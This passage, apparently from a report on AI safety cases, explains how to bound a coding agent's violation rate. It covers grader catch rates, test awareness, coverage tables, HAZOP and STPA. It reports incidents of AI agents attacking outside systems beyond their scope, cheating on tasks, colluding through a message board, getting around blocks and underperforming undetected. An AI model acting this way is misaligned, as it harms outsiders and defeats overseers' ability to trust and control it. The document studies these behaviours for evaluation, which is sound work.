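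### Faulty scenarios and missing opportunities

In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. But a setup error gave both models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. The runs are therefore still evidence of what the models could do from a foothold inside the network, but not of whether they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

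That fault made the models look more capable. A fault in a behavioural check can easily make the agent look better behaved, because a run that breaks down before the agent reaches the forbidden folder is logged as clean.

Scenario writers can also forget to tell the agent where the limit is. In July 2026, agents in AISI's cybersecurity tests took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack, and AISI had given them internet access partly so they could download tools. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use that access, and AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. The actions were still violations, but they are weaker evidence of how agents behave when the instructions are clear. Before testing the coding agent, the company should ask two engineers who did not write the scenario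 what the agent may do in it, and revise the scenario if their answers differ.

The reply to an agent's question can undermine a scenario. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's simulated tests of whether the model would attack outsiders while working on a cybersecurity exercise. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced such attacks in early testing, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82 percent of runs. Each time, the test software sent a standard message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44 percent of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic.

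The company's definition allows an action if the agent asks and someone says yes, so its test software must not send a message that the agent could read as approval. The simplest fix is for the software to reply that nobody is available and that the agent should not assume approval. But if the released agent will sometimes run overnight with an automatic reply like AISI's, the company should test that too, because the agent will face the same ambiguity in real use.

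Next, the reviewer needs to know how often the agent had a chance to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which an agent doing a browsing task could come across a message board containing instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. OpenAI recorded whether the agent found the board, whether it engaged with the board, and whether it followed the instructions.

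| Model | Found the board | Engaged with it | Followed the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | at least 97.5% | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | at least 97.5% | 27% | 0% |

The zero is meaningful because Astra often found the board, as the first column shows. If it had found the board in only 5 percent of runs, the same zero would have been nearly no evidence at all. In other tests, OpenAI ensures that the model has an opportunity to misbehave by starting the run just after the model has met a restriction.

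The coding company could do the same on blocked paths. Suppose the agent found the password in only 180 of the 300 runs (an invented figure). The upper bound on how often it uses a password it has found would then rise from 1.0 to 1.7 percent. The company should also run an agent instructed to overstep. If that agent can't complete a violation in some scenario, clean runs in that scenario are not evidence of restraint.

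A model can also lose the opportunity to complete a violation after starting it. Many of the simulated attacks in AISI's tests stalled when the model failed to create a false account, and some runs reached their budget before getting any further. Souly and colleagues therefore treat their rates for the later stages as lower bounds. This is another reason for the company to count attempts.

### Violations that the grader misses

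If a grader catches a share $s$ of violations, an agent with true rate $p$ has a recorded rate of $s \times p$. The clean-run formula puts a bound on the recorded rate, so the bound on the true rate is

$$p_{\max}=\frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{s}$$

With 300 clean runs and a grader that catches 80 percent of violations, the upper bound is 0.99 percent / 0.8, or about 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent. For the check with 6 recorded violations, the upper bound rises from 3.9 to about 4.9 percent.

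The correction is small, but it assumes the catch rate is known to be 80 percent. Suppose the company planted 50 violations and the grader caught 40 (invented figures). At 95 percent confidence, the catch rate could be as low as about 68 percent, which raises the bound to about 1.5 percent. Because the result now depends on two estimates, either of which could be wrong, the company's guaranteed confidence in it falls to 90 percent.

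An average catch rate can also hide a kind of violation that the grader always misses. A grader that reads only the log of file changes might catch every stray edit but miss every time the agent opens a confidential file. Its catch rate for that kind of violation is zero, so no number of clean runs can put a bound on how often the agent commits it. The planted violations should therefore include every kind in the definition, and some should be subtle. An agent told to break the rules may do so more obviously than one that gradually oversteps them, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

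False alarms are easier to handle than missed violations, provided a person reads every flagged run. If the agent strays in 1 run in 1,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1 clean run in 100, then 1,000 runs produce about ten false alarms for each real violation. Reading those eleven transcripts takes an afternoon. But nobody reads the other 989 unless the company plans for it, so violations the grader misses tend to go undetected.

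### What the joint testing exercise found about model graders

Companies increasingly use language models as graders because people cannot read thousands of long transcripts. In 2025, government institutes tested such graders in the third exercise of an international network. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and cared less about individual models' scores.

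Singapore led the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, with about 1,200 tools. Two other models judged the transcripts, and human annotators reviewed the judgements in their own languages.

The two model judges disagreed with the humans about 23 and 28 percent of the time on average. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans because they overlooked nuances and inconsistencies. UK AISI concludes that model judges can indicate the rough direction of results but cannot yet reliably replace human evaluators. Better models have appeared since, so the percentages may be out of date. Leniency is still worth checking for, because it makes an agent look safer.

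You can't work out a judge's catch rate, the share of violations it finds, from its disagreement rate alone. Suppose people find violations in 60 of 100 runs, and a judge disagrees with them on 23 (invented figures, apart from the 23). If every disagreement is a missed violation, the judge catches 37 of the 60, or 62 percent. If about half are false alarms, it catches about 80 percent. A company that reports only "77 percent agreement" has left out the catch rate, which its bound depends on. Where violations are rare, a judge that calls every run clean will agree with people nearly all the time while catching no violations.

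The agents also had low pass rates in the exercise. The rate in English was about 40 percent, and the best in any language was about 57 percent for one agent and 35 percent for the other. In the network's previous exercise, which tested conversations, the best rates were about 99 percent. The two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the comparison is only weak evidence that acting safely is harder than talking safely.

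The UK led the other half, on cybersecurity. Testers ran two open models on two public sets of tasks, ten times per task, and varied one setting at a time. Making the output more random lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the computing budget produced almost no extra successes. By reading transcripts, the testers also found that the agents had met faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. A different approach could still have solved those tasks, but the faults may have lowered the scores. Reading transcripts is also how the coding company would find out that some of its clean runs were really broken.

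Human review is the usual remedy for a lenient grader. In the Astra tests, researchers repeatedly revised the instructions for their model judges and checked the judges' decisions against their own. AISI has published a statistical framework for assessing such graders. The company needs people to grade at least a sample of transcripts without seeing the model's verdict, since a reader who has already seen "no violation" is likely to agree.

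### One set of runs, three scores

Even a grader that describes every run correctly needs a rule for turning descriptions into a score. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tried to find the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated its time horizon in three ways.

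| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in every row. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

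METR had a standard rule but still would not call even the 11.3 hours robust, because the figure depended so heavily on detecting the cheating. It instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

The coding company could face a similar choice over unstated limits. If the agent changed the shared setting and then changed it back in 9 further runs (an invented number), counting those runs as violations would raise the violation rate from 2 to 5 percent. The company's definition counts them because the agent issued the command. Where the definition leaves the choice open, the company should report the result under each reasonable rule and not rely on a conclusion that holds under only one.

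### The tested system and the released system

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 show that a rate measured in one configuration can be hard to apply to another. The scenarios were simulated cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every response from the outside world, so nothing real was at risk. Astra tried to insert malicious code into software belonging to outsiders in 29 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, although AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

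AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity. That was the right setup for measuring what the model tends to attempt, but the 29 percent does not show how often the released product would succeed. Souly and colleagues expect that the classifiers would have blocked much of the behaviour.

Multiplying 29 percent by the share of attempts that the classifiers miss would also be wrong, because agents react to being blocked. In one of OpenAI's tests, a second model had just blocked Sol from running a command, and Sol tried to get around the block in 5 percent of runs. A safeguard can therefore stop one violation and create the opportunity for another. The company should run its checks with its safeguards off, to learn what the agent attempts, and again with them on, to learn what gets through and how the agent responds.

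One sentence in the instructions can affect an agent's behaviour as much as a safeguard. In the ten scenarios where early testing had most often produced attacks, Astra attacked outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. AISI then added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", and this fell to 4 of 49. If the company's test tickets contained a line like that and its engineers' tickets did not, the test results could greatly understate how often the agent acts out of scope.

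The company also cannot apply a correction measured on another model. OpenAI tested several models in realistic workplace applications, with and without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. With the policy, Sol's overall rate of bad outcomes fell from 18.8 to 8.0 percent, but Astra's fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent.

Two tests with the same settings can still rank models differently. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking problems and placed a decoy in the surrounding test infrastructure. With cyber safeguards off, Sol made a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI concludes from its whole set of evaluations that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but AISI's tests rank the two models the other way round. The rankings may differ because Astra has learned to leave test infrastructure alone but not outsiders,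 or because it reacted to the artificiality of one of the tests. A company that had seen only one of these results would have been too confident about which model to choose.

The configuration can also change after release. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers were off for some contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Tests run with the classifiers on would not have covered the system those contractors were using. The coding company should record the exact model, system prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards for every run, compare that record automatically with the live system, and reopen the safety case when the two differ.

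### Records that account for every run

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It used an AI agent because there were too many transcripts for people to read quickly. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found that the search had missed a set from tests that also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. The incident count had therefore been based on incomplete records for weeks, and readers could not have known this from the count alone.

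Simple bookkeeping guards against this. The test system numbers each run when it starts, and the company later lists every numbered run as clean, a violation, crashed or excluded, with a reason. The report on Zero Energy does this well on a small scale, since it states that one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs ended because of an unrelated infrastructure problem.

Missing runs can matter even when there are few of them. Suppose the company started 312 runs on stated limits, and the log contains 300, all clean (the 312 is invented). If the missing 12 include one violation, the upper bound rises from 1.0 to 1.5 percent. If the agent caused some of the crashes by doing something forbidden, a reviewer needs to see the missing runs more than any others.

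A reviewer should be able to trace any figure in the case to the transcripts behind it. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Published corrections are also part of the record. In September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests after finding a misconfiguration, and added a dated note to the system card. Without such a note, anyone who had copied an old score into a safety case could not have known that the evidence had changed.

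### How testers measure test awareness

A check can satisfy all these conditions and still mislead if the agent recognises that it is being tested. Test awareness can lower the violation rate if the agent behaves better when it thinks it is being observed, or raise the rate if the agent decides that nothing it does in a simulation can cause harm. Souly and colleagues think that awareness of the simulation may have caused some of Astra's attacks, though they still find the behaviour concerning.

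The most direct way to look for test awareness is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. The same year, Anthropic reported that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) recount these figures in *EvalDetectBench* and warn that they are lower bounds, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

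Counting remarks can also mislead in the other direction. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, that model made about 30 percent more remarks about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and a change in their wording than to any large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

Testers can also ask. They show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts and found that models could often tell. Li and colleagues have since refined the method. They put up to five yes-or-no questions to the model about each transcript $\tau$, and score the answers as

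$$P(\text{eval})(\tau)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k$$

where $K$ is the number of questions and $v_k$ is 1 if the model answers "test" and 0 if it answers "real use". They then calculate how often a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on 746 transcripts, 413 of which came from tests. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. The best 2025 result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' transcripts, but the two studies used different transcripts, so the figures don't show a decline.

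The measurement has its own biases. All the models judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use than those from other model families. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25 percent of the variation in scores and could change which model ranked first. The choice of questions also mattered, because questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another.

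Even a perfect score would show only that a model can recognise tests when asked. While working, it might not consider whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper limit on spontaneous awareness of tests, provided that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can use a third method. They find patterns that appear when the model recognises a test, strengthen or suppress them, and see whether its behaviour changes. Several studies have found that it does. This is the best evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour rather than merely accompanying it, but an outside firm that only rents access to a model cannot collect it.

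The coding company could try a cruder version by running the same scenarios with a note saying the ticket is a drill, with a note saying the work will go live, and with no note. A large difference would show that the agent's beliefs affect its behaviour. If the agent committed no violations in any version, the company would have learned little, because the agent might not have believed the notes.

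### One weakness in all five checks

Suppose the agent recognises a share $a$ of the test runs as tests and never commits a violation in those. If it strays at rate $p$ when it believes the work is real, the recorded rate is

$$(1-a)\times p$$

With 300 clean, independent runs and perfect grading, the upper bound on $p$ is 2.0 percent if the agent recognises half the runs as tests, and 9.9 percent if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises 99 in 100, the runs rule out almost nothing. If it recognises all of them, the company would learn nothing about the agent's behaviour in real work, however many runs it added.

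Most of the other faults affect only part of the evidence. A badly written ticket spoils one scenario, and a grader that can't see file reads spoils the results for violations that involve reading files. Test awareness is a property of the agent, so it can affect every check. The stated-limits check, the long tasks and the outside firm's check could all come back clean because the agent recognised that it was being tested. This makes test awareness the clearest example of a shared flaw that limits how much repeated checks can add.

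An agent can probably recognise some checks as tests more easily than others. A password lying in plain view is more suspicious than a mislabelled folder, so an agent might recognise the most tempting scenarios and miss the dull ones. The checks would then be least informative about the violations the company most wants to rule out.

Fewer violations could even be a bad sign. METR took some comfort from Sol's open cheating because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such problems, since the models might have learned to hide them. This worry depends on whether the monitoring still works, which a developer can test by planting misbehaviour for the monitors to find.

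OpenAI ran tests of this kind on Astra. Astra had fewer recorded failures than Sol in OpenAI's evaluations, but it was less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This is uncomfortably close to the combination METR described, although a model that can do this when told to may never do it unprompted.

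### What realistic scenarios can repair

Realistic scenarios give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. Anthropic concedes that its ways of measuring test awareness are imperfect, so it can't be sure how much these improvements have helped.

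OpenAI simulated Astra's internal release by running it on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff. Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol on matched tasks. Tasks like these include the messy details of real work, which test writers find hard to invent. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use, since outside customers will ask for different things.

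The coding company could easily copy both methods. It has years of old tickets, and it can restore the repository to its state on the day an engineer opened each ticket. That would remove clues that a scenario is a test, such as tidy folder names, identical phrasing across scenarios and a repository with no history.

Some clues are much harder to remove. AISI placed an agent in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. In the Astra simulations, a model simulated the outside world. AISI gave that model extra tools and told it to go back and fix its mistakes, but Astra still found real errors, including a bug in a simulated login puzzle.

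A realistic task can still look like a test. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about two sets of work-like tasks. It almost always answered that the motive for a task was to get the work done, but when asked where the same task came from, it usually called it a test. An agent may treat a ticket as a sensible job and still treat the result as something nobody will use.

More realistic checks are also more dangerous. In July 2026, AISI gave its agents live internet access so that their conditions would be closer to a human attacker's. In 19 of 122 attempts, the agents took unauthorised action on the real internet, some of it directed at real people. Willison quotes AISI as saying it doesn't know to what extent the model recognised this. As far as AISI knows, no harm resulted. A company cannot give its agent a live customer database to see whether the agent deletes it, so it has to simulate the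 most serious violations.

Testers also cannot prove that a scenario has fooled the agent. Anthropic chose its main case studies of misbehaving models from transcripts in which the model never said it was in a test, and acknowledged that this is far from enough. An agent is less likely to recognise a realistic scenario as a test, so the company may reasonably assume a smaller $a$, but it should label that figure as an assumption and show how the bound changes if the assumption is wrong.

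### Evidence from outside the checks

If the checks are inconclusive, the safety case may also need other evidence. Anthropic takes this view in its risk report and intends to keep arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in deployment.

Monitoring helps because the tasks are real, but an agent that can recognise a test may also work out when someone is watching. Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe, which would weaken confidence that they cannot exploit gaps in monitoring. There is also no deployment to monitor before a first release.

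A supervised pilot could provide some of that missing evidence. The company would give the agent real tickets, have engineers approve each change before it took effect, and count the changes that fell outside the ticket's scope. But the agent might notice the approval step and behave better because of it. A pilot lasting a few weeks would also include too few rare situations to show much about how the agent handles them.

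The permission barrier avoids the problem, because a file system blocks a forbidden write whatever the agent believes about its situation. But the barrier does not stop the agent from opening a confidential file that it has access to but does not need for its ticket. To catch violations like that, the company still depends on its checks and on what it happens to find during the pilot.

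## Finding what the checks leave unshown

Even a well-made check covers only the circumstances its designers thought to include. The company has already noticed, by luck, that none of its five checks combines an unstated limit with an obstacle. A coverage gap is a circumstance within the claim for which no check supplies enough evidence. The coding agent's case has four kinds of gap. All the details in the table are invented.

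| Kind of gap | Example from the coding agent's case |
|---|---|
| A known facet with no check | The ticket leaves the limit unstated *and* the agent can finish only by overstepping |
| A facet with too few runs | Tasks that last for hours, with 40 runs |
| A circumstance nobody listed | Several copies of the agent work in the repository at once and leave notes for one another |
| A change after testing | Six weeks after release, the company gives the agent a memory that lasts from one ticket to the next |

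The company can find the first two gaps by reading its own records. The notes between copies are harder to find, because nothing in the records would lead anyone to look for them. The new memory is easy to spot on the day someone switches it on, if that person knows the safety case depends on it.

### Gaps in real evaluations

In 2026 METR had too few long tasks to measure long time horizons precisely. A model's time horizon is the length of task it manages half the time, and METR estimated it from a suite of 228 tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only 5 of these would take a person 16 hours or more. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March, it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR called measurements in that range unstable and does not give precise estimates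 above 16 hours.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that 82 of METR's 228 tasks take a person less than four minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98 percent of those. These results add almost no information about where the model starts to fail. The evidence on long tasks was also weak, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26.

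The shortage mattered much less while models failed at long tasks. It became serious because the models improved, so a test suite can develop a gap even if nobody changes it. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer in November 2026. METR's researchers still had trouble keeping up, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe the capabilities in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) as getting harder to measure.

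A false assumption can also hide a gap. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate each agent from the others. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings. The agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

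Anyone who took the sandboxes as proof of isolation had no reason to test how the agents behaved as a group. The messages also undermine the bounds on the coding agent's violation rate, which assume independent runs. 1,200 agents that share advice may provide far less evidence than 1,200 independent runs. The coding company should check that its test runs cannot communicate before counting them as independent.

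In January 2026, METR also reported moving its evaluations from its own test software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI developed. METR ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, probably because its prompts and tools suited them slightly better. The differences were modest, but the coding company's claim allows so few violations that even a small shift could make it false.

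### Building a coverage table

A coverage table lists the circumstances that the claim covers and the evidence for each. The company should take the list of circumstances from the claim, because a list taken from the checks would leave out any circumstance that has no evidence.

The company goes through each part of the claim. It takes the terminal and the ticket system from the list of tools, and reading, changing and sending from the definition of a violation. It writes a row for every circumstance that could plausibly affect whether the agent oversteps. It enters the number of runs only after the rows are written, and leaves out any runs that never reached the limit under test. Part of the result might look like this, with all figures invented or calculated from invented ones.

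| Circumstance | Runs | Violations | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stated, short task | 300 | 0 | Rate could be as high as 1.0% |
| Limit unstated, short task | 300 | 6 | Evidence against the subclaim |
| Limit stated, hours of work | 40 | 0 | Rate could be as high as 7.2% |
| Limit unstated, obstacle | 0 | – | No check |
| Limit unstated, hours of work | 0 | – | No check |
| A confidential file is open to the agent but irrelevant to the ticket | 0 | – | No check aims at this, though a grader might catch it by chance |

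Every row has too few runs and too few different scenarios to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. METR (2026) estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths to measure the length of task that a model completes 99 percent of the time. With less variety, the suite could miss a type of task that the AI would fail in actual use. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is ten times lower than the 1 in 100 in METR's estimate, so by the same reasoning the company would need around 3,000 different tickets per facet, and its larger checks have 30 each.

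Next, the company looks for rows that are too broad. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length clearly affects whether it succeeds. If the coding agent's 6 violations came from two or three scenarios, the company should find out what those scenarios have in common and give scenarios with that feature their own row.

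The last step is to estimate how much each gap could matter. A circumstance counts towards the overall violation rate in proportion to its share of real tickets, and where the company has no evidence, it can't rule out that the agent would commit a violation on every such ticket. As an invented example, suppose 1 ticket in 200 combines an unstated limit with an obstacle. If the agent overstepped on a fifth of those tickets, those violations alone would use up the whole allowance of 1 in 1,000.

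### Working back from harm

A team that forgot some circumstances when it wrote the checks will probably forget them again when it writes the table. Hazard analysis gives the team another starting point. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the standard definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For the coding agent, write access to another team's settings is a hazard, and a wrong edit that reaches customers is a hazardous event.

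Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to find ways a plant could depart from its design. A team takes one step of a process, writes down what should happen, and applies a fixed list of guide words such as "no", "more" and "late". Each word suggests a deviation. The team then looks for the causes of each deviation and traces its consequences to any harm.

The company could apply HAZOP to the step where *the agent reads the ticket and learns which folder it may change*. The deviations below are invented.

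| Guide word | Deviation | Covered by a check? |
|---|---|---|
| No | The ticket names no folder | Yes, by unstated limits |
| More | The named folder also contains another team's code | No |
| As well as | A file adds instructions that no principal gave | Yes, by planted instructions |
| Other than | The engineer names the wrong folder | No |
| Late | The engineer narrows the limit after the agent has started | No |

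One step has produced three circumstances that none of the checks covers. The wrong folder is an awkward one because an agent that obeys the ticket commits no violation under the company's definition, yet could still break a service. No check of authorised scope will count that harm, so the company needs to address it elsewhere, for instance by having a second engineer confirm the folder.

HAZOP works well for a process with clear steps, but it can miss problems that arise between several people and programs, each of which is doing what it should. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a method for finding those. It has four steps:

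1. **Name the loss and the hazard.** The loss is an outage for customers. The hazard is that a change nobody authorised reaches the live service.
2. **Draw who controls what.** Engineers direct the agent through tickets, the agent changes the repository through commands, and the permission system blocks some of those commands. Files and test results carry information back to the agent.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** An action can be unsafe because someone fails to take it, takes it when they shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too early or too late. Here, the agent edits a shared settings file when no principal has permitted it.
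4. **Work out how that could happen.** The ticket might be silent, or the agent might have read it before an engineer withdrew permission. Another copy of the agent might also have left a comment in the file saying that the settings are safe to edit.

The fourth step reveals the notes that copies of the agent leave for each other. The company's facets all describe one agent and one ticket, so nobody who studied only those facets would have thought of the notes. The drawing shows every route by which information reaches the agent, including a file that other copies can write to.

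A language model can add ideas to the list with little effort, but people should check it and add their own. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

### Should the case start from hazards or from tests?

Feakins and colleagues think most safety cases for frontier AI start in the wrong place. Developers justify these cases by pointing to their long use in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, but that justification holds only if developers also adopt those industries' methods. Feakins and colleagues argue that developers who borrow only the name should describe their work as presenting evidence at deployment.

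The main complaint from Feakins and colleagues is that, in much of the work they review, a model counts as safe because its developer tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument. For AI, Feakins and colleagues want evidence from the system's whole life, including the choice of training data, the training methods, deployment and monitoring afterwards.

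Developers first identify the hazards, then eliminate those they can and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. They record each hazard and the action taken in a hazard log. A named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or reduce it further. British safety law sets the standard at "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the owner to stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

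Feakins and colleagues draw a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events sit beneath it: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument then splits into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Test results appear as evidence that a particular control works.

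The same approach would change the coding agent's case. A hazard-led company would start with the outage and ask what could cause it, rather than start with five checks and look for a claim they support. Before testing anything, it might decide to withhold write access to shared settings, which would remove a hazard that the checks could only have measured.

Starting from hazards has problems too. Feakins and colleagues concede that it is unclear which hazardous events developers should identify for frontier AI. Engine makers can draw on a long record of failures, but no comparable record exists for agents. The paper's example starts from two hazardous events that already worried AI researchers, so it does not test whether hazard analysis would find a new one. The paper's appeal to other industries is also weaker than it looks, given Habli's own concession that robust evidence for safety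 cases is lacking.

Tests can also uncover behaviour that nobody predicted. In an evaluation on ordinary web pages, a model sent the police a false tip, and a hazard team might never have thought of that risk. A company that buys its model can't supply evidence about choices made in training, because only the developer has it.

For the coding agent, the company should still start with hazards. They give it a reason to test a circumstance even when it has no suitable check, and they show where changing the design would be better than testing. The company should treat its list of hazards as provisional and add to it whenever a run reveals a new one. If nobody updates the case from test results, the company would repeat the mistake that Feakins and colleagues criticise.

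### Combinations of conditions

The company's checks differ in four conditions: the limit is unstated, an obstacle blocks the permitted route, a file urges overstepping, and the work takes hours. Each can be present or absent, so there are $2^4 = 16$ combinations. The five checks cover the plain ticket and each condition on its own, which is five of the 16.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations. Software testers often cover every *pair* of conditions instead. Four conditions form 6 pairs, and each pair has 4 settings (both absent, both present, or either one alone), for a total of 24. The company's checks cover 18. The missing 6 are the cases in which both conditions are present, including the unstated limit with an obstacle.

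Five checks could have covered all 24 pairs. One would use plain tickets, and each of the other four would omit a different condition and include the rest. If the company also distinguished reading, changing and sending, the number of combinations would rise from 16 to 48, but six kinds of scenario could still cover every pair.

Combining three complications in one scenario saves work but makes the results harder to interpret. If the agent oversteps, the company won't know which complication was responsible. One complication can also hide another, as when the agent stops to report a suspicious file and never reaches the obstacle. The company would do better to keep its five checks and add the six missing pairs as separate kinds of scenario, for a total of 11.

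Testing every pair of conditions still leaves larger combinations untested. An agent might overstep only when the limit is unstated, an obstacle is in the way and it has already spent three hours on the ticket. Pairwise testing works well for ordinary software because many faults depend on only one or two conditions. It is an open question whether the same is true of an agent's misbehaviour, so the company should also test a few of the larger combinations that its hazard analysis suggests.

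### Comparing the checks with real work

All the methods so far depend on someone imagining a circumstance, but logs of real work can contain circumstances that nobody imagined. The company should draw a random sample of last year's tickets and have two engineers separately assign each one to a row of the coverage table. A ticket that fits no row needs a new one, and a disagreement between the engineers shows that a row is unclear. The counts also provide an estimate of each row's share of real work, including the share of tickets with unstated limits, and the top claim depends on that share.

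A sample can miss rare kinds of ticket. A kind that is absent from 300 random tickets could still make up 1 percent of the total, according to the clean-run formula.

The comparison matters because test writers prefer tasks they can score. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring biases AI benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. These findings concern capability, but behavioural checks have a similar bias. A scenario with a clearly stated limit is the easiest to grade, and four of the company's five checks use one.

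Real use can also reveal differences that don't show in an average. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that coding agents working on their own inside OpenAI succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent that involved launching one, and 25 percent that involved writing code to serve models to users. If the coding agent's violation rate varies as much between kinds of work, the company should sort its tickets by subject as well as by the type of limit.

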